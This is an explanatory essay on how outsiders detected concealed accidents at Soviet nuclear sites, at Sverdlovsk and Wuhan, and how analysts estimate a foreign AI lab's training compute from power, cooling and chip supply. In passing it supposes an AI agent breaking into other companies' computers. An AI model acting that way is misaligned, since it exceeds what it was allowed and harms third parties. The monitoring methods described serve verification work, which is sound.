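The Oak Ridge team corrected Medvedev where his figures were implausible. He had estimated that there were a billion curies of strontium-90 around one lake, more than the United States had in its waste tanks at Hanford, its main plutonium site, after some 25 years of production. The team estimated 100,000 to 1 million curies. Even this now looks too high for the explosion alone, since Johnston's Archive gives about 54,000 curies of strontium-90 for the whole area downwind. Auerbach had suspected that the plant also used the lake for routine waste, which might explain the difference.

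In *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980), Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach wrote that the existence of the contaminated zone seemed confirmed, but its cause remained in dispute. Soran and Stillman reviewed the case at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, at the Department of Energy's request. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982), they rejected the idea of a waste accident and blamed years of carelessness: contaminated cooling water released into the Techa River, acid fumes from the chemical plant, and perhaps radioactive dust blowing off a dried-out waste pond. In their account, officials had burned the villages to keep farmers away from the poisoned river.

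They were wrong about the explosion, which Soviet officials confirmed in 1989, but right about much else. Mayak had discharged liquid waste into the Techa from 1949 to 1952, and wind spread contamination from a lake shore between 1967 and 1970. Oak Ridge had the better explanation for the main event. Its list of possible causes included an explosion of nitrate salts in a waste tank, the cause given in later Soviet accounts. Anyone abroad would have struggled to separate three overlapping releases using papers that mentioned none of them.

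### Chernobyl's first days

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Soviet leaders knew early that morning and had officials at the plant within hours, according to the CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), but they imposed an information blackout. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff at first suspected their own plant, then found the contamination had come from outside. The Swedes asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet news agency announced the accident.

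In *Implications of the Chernobyl Disaster*, a preliminary paper from the first days after the accident, CIA analysts admitted that they had no evidence of it before the Swedish disclosures. This disturbed them especially because the plant was in a region that NATO watched for signs of war. But they had been looking mainly for military preparations, which don't look much like a fire at a power station.

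The analysts were at first confused about the casualties and timing. Moscow had said that two people died. If this was true, they reasoned, the plant's staff had probably had warning of a meltdown, perhaps as much as 24 hours, and got out in time. But they had also heard rumours of hundreds or even thousands of deaths, so they rightly marked the question as very uncertain. The reactor had actually blown up within moments of losing control, with no time to evacuate anyone. Two workers died that night, and about 30 people in all had died by the end of the summer. The official figure was accurate at first, but the analysts drew the wrong conclusion from it because they pictured a slow meltdown.

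Satellites were more useful for assessing the damage at Chernobyl than for giving the first warning of the accident. The cover of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on the accident shows a Landsat image of the plant and the fire, dated 29 April, the day after the Soviet announcement. An image like this can confirm where a fire is and whether it is still burning, but not how many people have died or what the operators did.

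Measurements made abroad were better for working out the physics. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated roughly when the accident had happened and used fission products collected in Europe to work out the chemical conditions during two releases from the reactor. American agencies could later compare the Soviet figures for the release with readings from other countries, so the Soviet government was no longer the only source of data, though it could still delay the news.

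### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, air monitors across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced in reactor fuel. The amounts were harmless, but the cloud covered most of the continent and no country had reported an accident. After almost two years of analysis, Masson, Steinhauser, Zok and colleagues traced the cloud to a nuclear reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak, in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (July 2019).

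The team had about 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of material that fell to the ground. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports 176 measuring stations in 29 countries. The estimated release was 250 terabecquerels, or about 6,800 curies. Hanford released about 14 terabecquerels of the same isotope into the air between 1944 and 1972.

Romania was an early suspect because some of the highest readings came from there, but it also had the most useful data. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* explains that most European stations took weekly readings, while several dozen Romanian sites took them several times a day. A weekly sample can show that a cloud passed, but not when or in which direction. The Romanian readings showed it crossing the country from east to west between 29 September and 3 October,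 so the source was further east. Four sites within 20 kilometres of Mayak had also recorded high levels in the last week of September.

The team also ruled out a crashed satellite. From the age of the ruthenium, they inferred that a plant had processed fuel within about two years after it left a reactor, possibly to make a cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy. The evidence for a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals is strong, the evidence for Mayak itself is somewhat weaker, and the link to the experiment is a hypothesis.

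Mayak and its owner, the state company Rosatom, denied that any accident had happened, as the columnist Bershidsky (2019) noted. A commission that Russia initiated met in January and April 2018 and concluded that it had too little data to verify any explanation, according to The Watchers (2019). Nobody outside Russia has established what failed inside the plant or whether any workers were hurt.

### Why one secret lasted so much longer

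The release in 1957 was roughly 300 times as radioactive as the one in 2017, yet it stayed hidden from the public for nineteen years, mainly because the heavy fallout landed well inside the Soviet Union, where the government controlled the measurements. Evidence reached other countries only through travellers, émigrés and scientific papers. The clouds of 1986 and 2017 crossed borders and passed over instruments that Moscow did not control. Outsiders could likewise detect some accidents at AI labs and miss others. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers leaves traces in their logs, while a failure confined to the lab's own network may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

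In each case, the government had reasons to keep quiet. Mayak was a secret weapons plant. The CIA thought Gorbachev stayed silent about Chernobyl until 14 May partly to limit his own responsibility and partly to give his experts time to get control. The plant suspected in 2017 belonged to a state company with a reputation to protect, though no public evidence shows that this was why it denied the accident.

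The US government also kept quiet about the Urals accident. In January 1978 the Department of Energy told Congress that it had known about the accident for some time before the CIA's reports became public. The CIA had released those reports only after an anti-nuclear group requested them. It withheld fifteen other documents, citing the need to protect classified material, intelligence sources and methods, and personal privacy. Those reasons could justify withholding particular documents, but they don't fully explain why the government never mentioned the accident.

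The department may also have had a motive to prefer a cause other than a waste explosion, which is what actually happened. The United States stored similar waste in steel tanks, and the department told Congress that its own safety studies had found no credible way for such waste to explode. Soran and Stillman acknowledged that the allegations about Kyshtym mattered to the American debate over waste disposal. No document shows that officials hid the accident to protect their own programme.

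Asking the Soviets directly didn't help. In 1978, an American nuclear safety delegation showed its Soviet hosts a newspaper article about the accident. The hosts replied that they knew nothing about it and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power plants. Eight years later, in its first paper on Chernobyl, the CIA expected pressure to share what it knew with other governments, and doubted that the world would consider protecting its sources equally important.

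## How governments judged the safety of foreign biological laboratories

A foreign biological laboratory is harder to judge than a foreign power station because the same building can serve medicine or war. Vaccine makers and weapon makers grow the same microbes in the same kinds of vats and filter the air in the same way. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which both the United States and the Soviet Union joined, allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes but forbids it for weapons. Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends largely on its owners' purpose and how much material they keep. When a microbe escapes, outsiders learn that a safeguard failed and may also learn what the staff were making, as happened after an anthrax outbreak in a Soviet city in 1979. Questions about both a
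 possible accident and the nature of the laboratory work have also complicated the search for the origin of COVID-19.

### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or breathing in the spores, but they do not pass it to one another. American agencies had long suspected that Compound 19, a military microbiology base in the south of the city, was doing weapons research.

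The CIA picked up rumours of an accident there in October 1979. In its first report, the agency mentioned 40 to 60 deaths but found too little evidence to blame illegal weapons work, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). More detailed stories reached Western newspapers early in 1980. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring, which the agencies had held for most of a year. They found signs, previously unrecognised, of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

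The agencies stated their conclusions in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department sent to its Moscow embassy in March 1980. The committee judged that the disease was probably pulmonary (inhaled) anthrax and that it came from an accident at the military base. Because so many people had fallen ill, it reasoned that the base must have held more of the microbe than peaceful work would need. It considered and rejected a mishap in making or testing vaccines as the explanation, and concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the base. In a partial dissent, the State Department agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the base was still producing them.

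This assessment covers an accident and then intent, and it links the two with an estimate of a quantity that nobody had measured.

The American embassy asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry for an explanation in the middle of March. Before the ministry replied, leaks from the White House had spread the accusation of treaty-breaking around the world. Meselson (1988) reported in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that some people thought this had ruined any chance of settling the matter quietly. Moscow replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. By then it could hardly have told the truth. A government that admits to a reactor accident admits only to incompetence, since reactors are legal, but admitting that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 would have strengthened the American case that the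 Soviet Union was breaking a treaty.

### Meselson's doubts and the Moscow talks

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He thought the Soviet explanation, that people had eaten bad meat, might be right, mainly because of the timing. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalled that textbooks gave inhaled anthrax an incubation period of five to seven days. A cloud of spores passes in hours, so its victims should all have fallen ill within about a week, but new cases had appeared for six weeks. Bad meat could explain the later cases because it could sit in refrigerators and go on infecting people.

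American analysts had noticed the same problem but explained it differently, supposing that a cloud had caused the early deaths and that meat from contaminated cattle had caused the later ones. Both sides assumed too short a delay between inhaling spores and falling ill. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores can stay alive in the lungs for many weeks before they cause disease.

Meselson also misread a good clue. A Soviet veterinary journal had named some villages where livestock had died, and when he found them on a map, four were in a straight line. He thought a road might explain the pattern.

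In August 1986 Meselson spent several days in Moscow with four Soviet physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their account. They reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. They traced the outbreak to one 29-ton lot of animal feed, made from slaughterhouse waste at a plant in nearby Aramil and sold between 25 and 29 March. They said that workers at the plant had not read the pressure gauges on the sterilising equipment and had moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows, and that infected animals had then gone to private markets in the south of the city.

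This account was persuasive partly because it was unflattering to the Soviet side, which was admitting to an accident, though at a feed plant. Meselson did not accept all of it. He wrote "(how?)" beside the estimate that hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten infected meat. The doctors told him that about 30 percent of the patients worked at a single ceramics factory, which they attributed to a delivery of infected carcasses, and that no military personnel had fallen ill. Both details now look more important than they did then.

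Three Soviet health officials presented the same account to American audiences in April 1988. That September, in a newsletter published by the Federation of American Scientists, Meselson described it as "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. An editorial in the same newsletter called the evidence for the American accusations "largely discredited". Many years later, Meselson told Statecraft that he had only been reporting what the Russians said, and that readers had mistaken it for his own belief. The record doesn't fully support this, since according to Wampler and Blanton he also testified to the Senate in 1989 that the evidence favoured the Soviet explanation.

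### The fieldwork of 1992 and 1993

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson was able to take a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, set out to learn where each victim had been when the infection happened. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they pieced together the cases from other sources:

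- a government list of 68 people who had died, drawn up to compensate their families;
- interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 people on that list, and with nine survivors or their relatives;
- gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims;
- notes on 42 autopsies, which local pathologists had kept;
- hospital lists of about 110 patients whom doctors had screened for anthrax.

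This gave the investigators 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77, and mapped where each of these people had probably spent the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city and included the ceramics factory. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it.

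The movements of five infected men and weather records from the city's airport date the release to Monday 2 April. The men lived and worked elsewhere, but they were reservists who attended classes at an army base next to Compound 19, starting that morning and going home each evening. They must therefore have breathed in the spores during the day, on or after 2 April. The first patients fell ill on 4 April, and between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings.

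Sheep and cows had also died in six villages south of the city, the furthest 50 kilometres from the compound, and all six lay on a continuation of the strip. Infected feed or meat would have spread the disease along roads and through markets, so a pattern this straight required wind.

Russian officials had objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have made far more people ill near the base than further away. The team answered with a standard model of how a plume spreads, in which the dose along the plume's centre falls 40-fold between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source. But the plume also widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only fourfold.

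The same model gave an estimate of how much had escaped. About 2 percent of the workers in the factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometres downwind, had caught anthrax. Under one set of assumptions, drawn from monkey experiments and an American military estimate for humans, a dose of nine spores would kill 2 percent of people, and a release of about 4 billion spores would have delivered that dose at the pipe shop. Under another set, the release was 150 times larger. The estimates range by weight from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

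### What the accident revealed about the weapons programme

The fieldwork showed where the anthrax came from but not what the base was doing with it, because a gram or less could have escaped from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. Russians provided the proof of a weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, privately told President Bush in February 1992 that the accident had happened at a biological weapons installation, and said much the same in public that May. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme who had defected, described industrial production of anthrax at Compound 19. The 1980 intelligence committee was therefore right about the programme, but its argument from the quantity released was weak. American weapons experts still insisted in the 1990s that pounds of anthrax must have escaped,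 and one said that he and his colleagues had "hooted" at Meselson's figure.

Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* gives the most detailed account of the failure, based on interviews with scientists, doctors and technicians from the city and colleagues of people who had worked at the institute. A day crew removed two filters from a spore dryer to check them. The night crew did not get the message, started the dryer, and needed three hours to shut it down. This timing is hard to reconcile with the fieldwork, because the reservists were at the base only during the day, and Meselson told Statecraft that he did not know whether the filter story was true. But an ordinary mistake at a shift change is a believable cause, and no foreign analyst could have predicted it from a satellite photograph.

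The secrecy also made the accident worse. According to Scientific American, the commander told Moscow what had happened, and his superiors told him to keep quiet. Doctors in the city did not confirm anthrax until about 10 April, and might have saved more people if the base had warned them.

Even officials who wanted to be open might not have had the information to share. Meselson recalled that a Soviet diplomat in Geneva had to declare the location of Compound 19 under the treaty, but could not get the coordinates from his own defence ministry and asked Meselson for them. The programme continued after the accident, and the Soviet military moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan. Russia later went back to denying that it had ever had an offensive programme, and it has never let a foreigner into Compound 19. If two governments ever ban certain kinds of AI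 training, a lab that has an accident during banned work will have the same reason to hide it.

### The embassy cables about Wuhan

American officials judged safety practice at a laboratory in Wuhan before anyone suspected an accident there. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had built the laboratory, China's first at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment, where staff handle viruses such as Ebola. Construction took 11 years and cost $44 million, and the laboratory received national accreditation in February 2017.

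Chen, an American visitor, toured the building around the end of that October. *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory* describes four floors, with water treatment at the bottom, then laboratories and animal rooms, then ducts, and air filters at the top. A technician guided the tour and explained that the staff had to learn everything from zero and depended on colleagues who had worked in such laboratories abroad. The French laboratory that had helped with the construction did not train people to operate the building. Chen judged the staff's experience mainly from this conversation, and concluded that the institute needed help with training and would welcome it. Officials have blacked out a few lines of the notes, and the rest record no unsafe act.

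The U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018), a cable sent to Washington on 19 January, repeats much of this. Its best-known passage reports "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators" to run the laboratory safely. It adds that a university in Galveston, Texas, was reportedly training some of the technicians, and that the Chinese side wanted more help from the United States and international organisations. The cable also describes the institute's research on bat coronaviruses as valuable for predicting future outbreaks.

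The public first heard of the cable from The Washington Post's *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (April 2020). The columnist wrote that the diplomats had warned that this bat research risked a new SARS-like pandemic. That is stronger than the released text, in which the diplomats say that such viruses can probably infect people and that scientists should therefore keep studying them. The column also reported that the US government gave the laboratory no extra help in response. Before the State Department released the cable in July 2020, politicians had used its leaked contents to support what CNN (2020) called "unproven allegations" of a laboratory leak.

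The institute's staff had been frank about their shortage because they hoped for training, but two years later they faced an accusation. Other laboratories could reasonably conclude that it is safer to tell foreign visitors nothing.

The cable warned of a staff shortage in the new BSL-4 laboratory, but the institute did its coronavirus work mostly at lower levels of containment. U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning research group that obtained the cable's full text, reports in *Wuhan lab denied BSL4 access for SARS work without clear reasoning* that China's health commission had refused to let the coronavirus specialist Shi Zhengli use the BSL-4 laboratory for SARS experiments, and had given no reason. Officials had blacked out this refusal when they first released the cable. The group adds, from outside the cable, that the institute's own safety committee allowed staff to handle bat coronaviruses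 at BSL-2, two levels down, unless the experiments involved animals. The refusal and the BSL-2 rule are better evidence about the risk of a coronavirus accident than the cable's famous warning about a shortage of technicians.

### Later intelligence on Wuhan

Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, wrote a classified assessment in May 2020 that the government kept secret for six years. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the analysts listed four conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus:

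- the institute had a virus closely related to the one that causes COVID-19;
- it had a method for modifying coronaviruses;
- it ran experiments with the human receptor that the virus attaches to;
- it had safety failures or accidents in its coronavirus research.

They judged that all four conditions were present in the second half of 2019, but did not conclude that a leak had happened. The first three conditions describe hazard, but the fourth comes close to assuming a leak. The public can't judge the evidence for the fourth because censors blacked out large parts of the report.

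The analysts gave "equal weight" to three explanations: a leak of a modified virus, a leak of a natural virus, and natural spread from animals. Taken literally, this puts the chance of a laboratory origin at two in three, because two of the explanations involve a laboratory. If they had counted all leaks as one explanation, the chance would have been one in two. An email from March 2020, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in the same batch (ODNI, 2026), shows a more careful approach. Its writer, at the National Intelligence Council, could not imagine that China wasn't doing this kind of research, but thought an escape from high containment would be "extraordinary" and urged colleagues to set a very high threshold for blaming the institute.

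The same office published the fullest official findings on safety practice in June 2023. The agencies judged that some of the institute's researchers had probably handled SARS-like coronaviruses without adequate precautions at least some of the time before the pandemic. They had no evidence that a specific accident had started the pandemic, or that the institute had held the virus or a close ancestor beforehand. Several researchers had been ill in the autumn of 2019, but the agencies said this supported neither a laboratory origin nor a natural one, because other diseases could have caused the symptoms.

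US intelligence agencies disagree about where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. Townhall reprinted part of the 2023 list of their positions, and the CIA announced a new position in January 2025.

| Agency | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | An infected animal | Low |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | A laboratory incident | Moderate |
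| Department of Energy | A laboratory incident | Low |
| CIA, since January 2025 | A research-related incident | Low |

Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or questionable, not that the theory is improbable, so an agency can judge a theory to be the more likely one with low confidence. In 2023, all the agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. American intelligence has therefore treated the question of an accident at Wuhan separately from the question of a weapon, which it did not do for Sverdlovsk.

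American political leaders have shown less doubt. A 2025 White House page titled *Lab Leak* calls a leak the true origin of the disease. In June 2026, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* also treated a leak as fact, although the Livermore report released with it did not. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* still described the agencies as divided that month. In May, CIA officer James Erdman had testified that managers altered or buried analysts' findings that favoured a leak, which the CIA dismissed as political theatre. In November, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired officer disputed the government's claim that it could release no more.

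### Weak practice is not proof of an accident

Poor safety practice makes an accident more likely, but most laboratories with poor practice get through most years without a serious one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic in a given year and a careless one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. An inspector who finds the careless one has found ten times the risk and should press for repairs, but the chance that it has caused a pandemic that year is still only 1 in 1,000.

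Once an outbreak begins near a laboratory, an analyst has to compare the chance that the laboratory caused it with the chance that it arose naturally. Suppose that in a given year a careless laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an outbreak, a careful one has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a natural outbreak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in the same city. The chance that the laboratory was the source is then about 9 percent if it was careful and 50 percent if it was careless. Evidence of weak practice can therefore matter a great deal, but how much depends on the chance of a natural outbreak, which virologists dispute. Such evidence cannot settle the question alone, and an analyst must be careful not to count it twice, first as a reason to suspect the laboratory and then as confirmation.

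Evidence that an accident happened is different from evidence about how well a laboratory followed its rules. At Sverdlovsk, the map of cases, the dates and the wind direction all pointed to one compound, and would have done so even if the staff had followed every rule. The story of the missing filters explained the accident but was not needed to prove it. For Wuhan, comparable evidence might be a stored sample of the virus from before the outbreak, or a blood test showing that a laboratory worker was infected first. No government has published either. This is only weak evidence against a laboratory accident, because China controls most of the places where an investigator would look.

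### Scoring laboratories by country

Outsiders can also compare laboratories without secret sources. Global BioLabs, a project led by Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University, maps the world's BSL-4 laboratories. Its 2021 survey found 59 in 23 countries that were operating, under construction or planned. The 2023 edition found 69 in 27 countries, 51 of them operating. About three-quarters were in cities, which affects how many people an escaped pathogen could reach.

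The researchers recorded details such as each laboratory's location, size and type of owner, but they judged safety mostly by country. In 2021 they used the Global Health Security Index, which checks whether a country has laws, regulations, oversight agencies, policies and training for biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). Only about a quarter of the countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored high. Nine of the 23 countries belonged to an international group of biosafety regulators. Their 2023 edition scored national rules separately on biosafety, biosecurity and the oversight of research that others could misuse. Countries generally did best on biosafety and worst on the oversight of misuse, so a single combined score would have obscured their biosafety results, which matter most for accident risk.

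Wuhan shows the limits of using such scores to judge one laboratory from outside. The new building had national accreditation, and its scientists needed a permit for each dangerous virus, both of which would score well. But accreditation did not ensure that the laboratory had enough trained technicians, and the permit system kept Shi's SARS experiments out of the institute's most secure laboratory. The cable does not establish whether she did similar work at a lower biosafety level instead, but if she did, the strict permit rule made that work less safe. A national score is also the same for every laboratory in a country, so it could not have distinguished the new laboratory in Wuhan from the one China was planning in Harbin, or from the ordinary laboratories where the institute's staff handled bat viruses.

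National scores are most useful as a starting estimate when an analyst knows nothing else about a laboratory. They can also show which governments would be likely to hear of an accident, since a country without an oversight agency may have nobody whose job is to ask. A visitor's conversations with the technicians, or a frank account published by a scientist there, should count for much more than the score. For example, shortly before the pandemic, Yuan Zhiming, a professor at the Wuhan institute, wrote in a journal article that most Chinese laboratories lacked specialised biosafety managers.

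## Sizing the hazard: chips, buildings and power draw

A data centre that can train a frontier AI model is hard to miss, unlike a laboratory that stores a deadly virus, which can look like any other laboratory. The data centre holds tens of thousands of specialised chips, can draw as much electricity as a small city, and usually needs heavy outdoor cooling equipment. An analyst abroad can therefore estimate how much training a lab could do even if the lab publishes nothing.

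### From megawatts to training compute

The analyst finds the site, estimates its electrical power, converts the power into a number of chips, and converts the chips into arithmetic operations:

training compute = (power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into training the model. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

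A site with 300 megawatts (MW) of power can run about 214,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and utilisation is 40 percent, a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) would total about 7 × 10^26 operations, or FLOP. For comparison, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

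Published figures for a Chinese chip give a lower result. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the system's speed at 300 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.78 × 10^15 per chip. The system draws around 559 kilowatts (Shilov, *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*), or 1.46 kilowatts per chip, including networking and storage but not building cooling. Huawei's engineers reported 30 percent utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Utilisation can be lower in a large run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 18 percent and a steady rate of 21 percent, even on Nvidia chips, which have more mature software.

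| Assumptions about a 300 MW site | Chips | Utilisation | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures from the first example | 214,000 | 40% | 7.4 × 10^26 |
| Ascend 910C; all 300 MW reaches the computers | 206,000 | 30% | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| Ascend 910C; 300 MW also has to run the cooling | 147,000 | 30% | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| As above, with 76% of the racks full | 112,000 | 20% | 1.5 × 10^26 |

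The highest estimate is five times the lowest, though all of them assume the same site power. The number format can also change the estimate, because most AI chips work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, reaches 10^15 operations per second only in 8-bit.

An analyst who wants an upper limit on the hazard should use a row with generous assumptions, since the lab might fill every rack and run its chips well. The lower rows are a better guide to what the lab has probably trained already.

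### Finding a site and measuring its power

The research organisation Epoch AI does the most detailed public work of this kind. Its researchers first hear of most sites from company announcements, news reports and social media, according to its *Methodology*. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

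Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but cables still come out of it.

American local governments often publish air-quality permits, which list the number and size of a site's backup generators and so give a rough idea of its power. Companies also disclose a good deal. Other countries publish fewer permits, so an analyst in Beijing probably has an easier task than one in Washington. But Chinese local officials and companies like to advertise large projects. In August 2026, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* reported the completion of a 120,000-square-metre AI facility in Inner Mongolia and named its owner and city. *Verifying International Agreements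 on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that suppliers' records could reveal less public sites, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

Once analysts have found the site, power lines and substations indicate roughly how much electricity it could receive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that even public satellite images show the lines that feed aluminium smelters, which need comparable power. According to the same document, it is unlikely that any large data centre currently gets its power through buried lines. Infrared images can show whether a site is in use. A working data centre stays within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The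 same source warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

Epoch gets its main estimate of power from the cooling equipment. Its researchers used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, floor area, and the number and size of its fans. They multiply this by the number of units and subtract an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers. To get the whole site's power, they multiply the computers' power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others.

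At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and both estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it had only less direct figures to compare against, such as ones based on the number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of those. These checks make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch had adjusted it to fit the same reference data. Epoch expects four out of five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but in principle the cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate.

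Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the power draw at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, they could compare six sources, more than most Chinese sites offer. Those sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

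Outsiders can check Epoch's arithmetic more easily than its reading of the satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but sells its model to companies.

### A worked case in Inner Mongolia

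*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch, November 2026) examines Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips and left them out. In the other two zones, four finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computers.

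They then looked for signs that the buildings were operating. In some images the fans on the cooling towers had coloured "ghosts", which meant the fans were turning. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving object shows up in several places. One image appeared to show water vapour above a tower. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August.

Because no photograph shows which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye inferred the type from Huawei's own documents and from its sales over time, allowing four months between sale and use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* explains that they also assumed about 76 percent of the racks were full, the rate reported for the surrounding district. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch compares different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number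 of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same total theoretical 8-bit speed. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

All of Horinger's working chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at the speed and 30 percent utilisation given earlier. Epoch's margin of error gives a range of 1 to 4 × 10^26, which doesn't include uncertainty about utilisation. The campus is probably among the largest in China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity.

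But Huawei owns the chips and probably rents them to many customers. An analyst assessing one lab needs to know how many chips that lab can use at once, which the images do not show.

Reports about individual Chinese labs are less reliable. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan. If they are right, DeepSeek's 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would have almost exactly the same theoretical 8-bit speed as the chips now running at Horinger.

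### Counting chips from the supply side

Analysts can also estimate chip production, which can expose an implausible claim about a single site. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for 2026 from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component that most advanced AI chips need. It added up Huawei's stockpile, smuggled memory and new Chinese production, then included a chip model that can use a more ordinary kind of memory. The total was 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia would produce. Only about 320,000 of the chips would be Ascend 950DTs, so DeepSeek's reported order would take half a year's production at that rate.

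ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chips from every source in 2026 and estimated that China as a whole had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total at the time.

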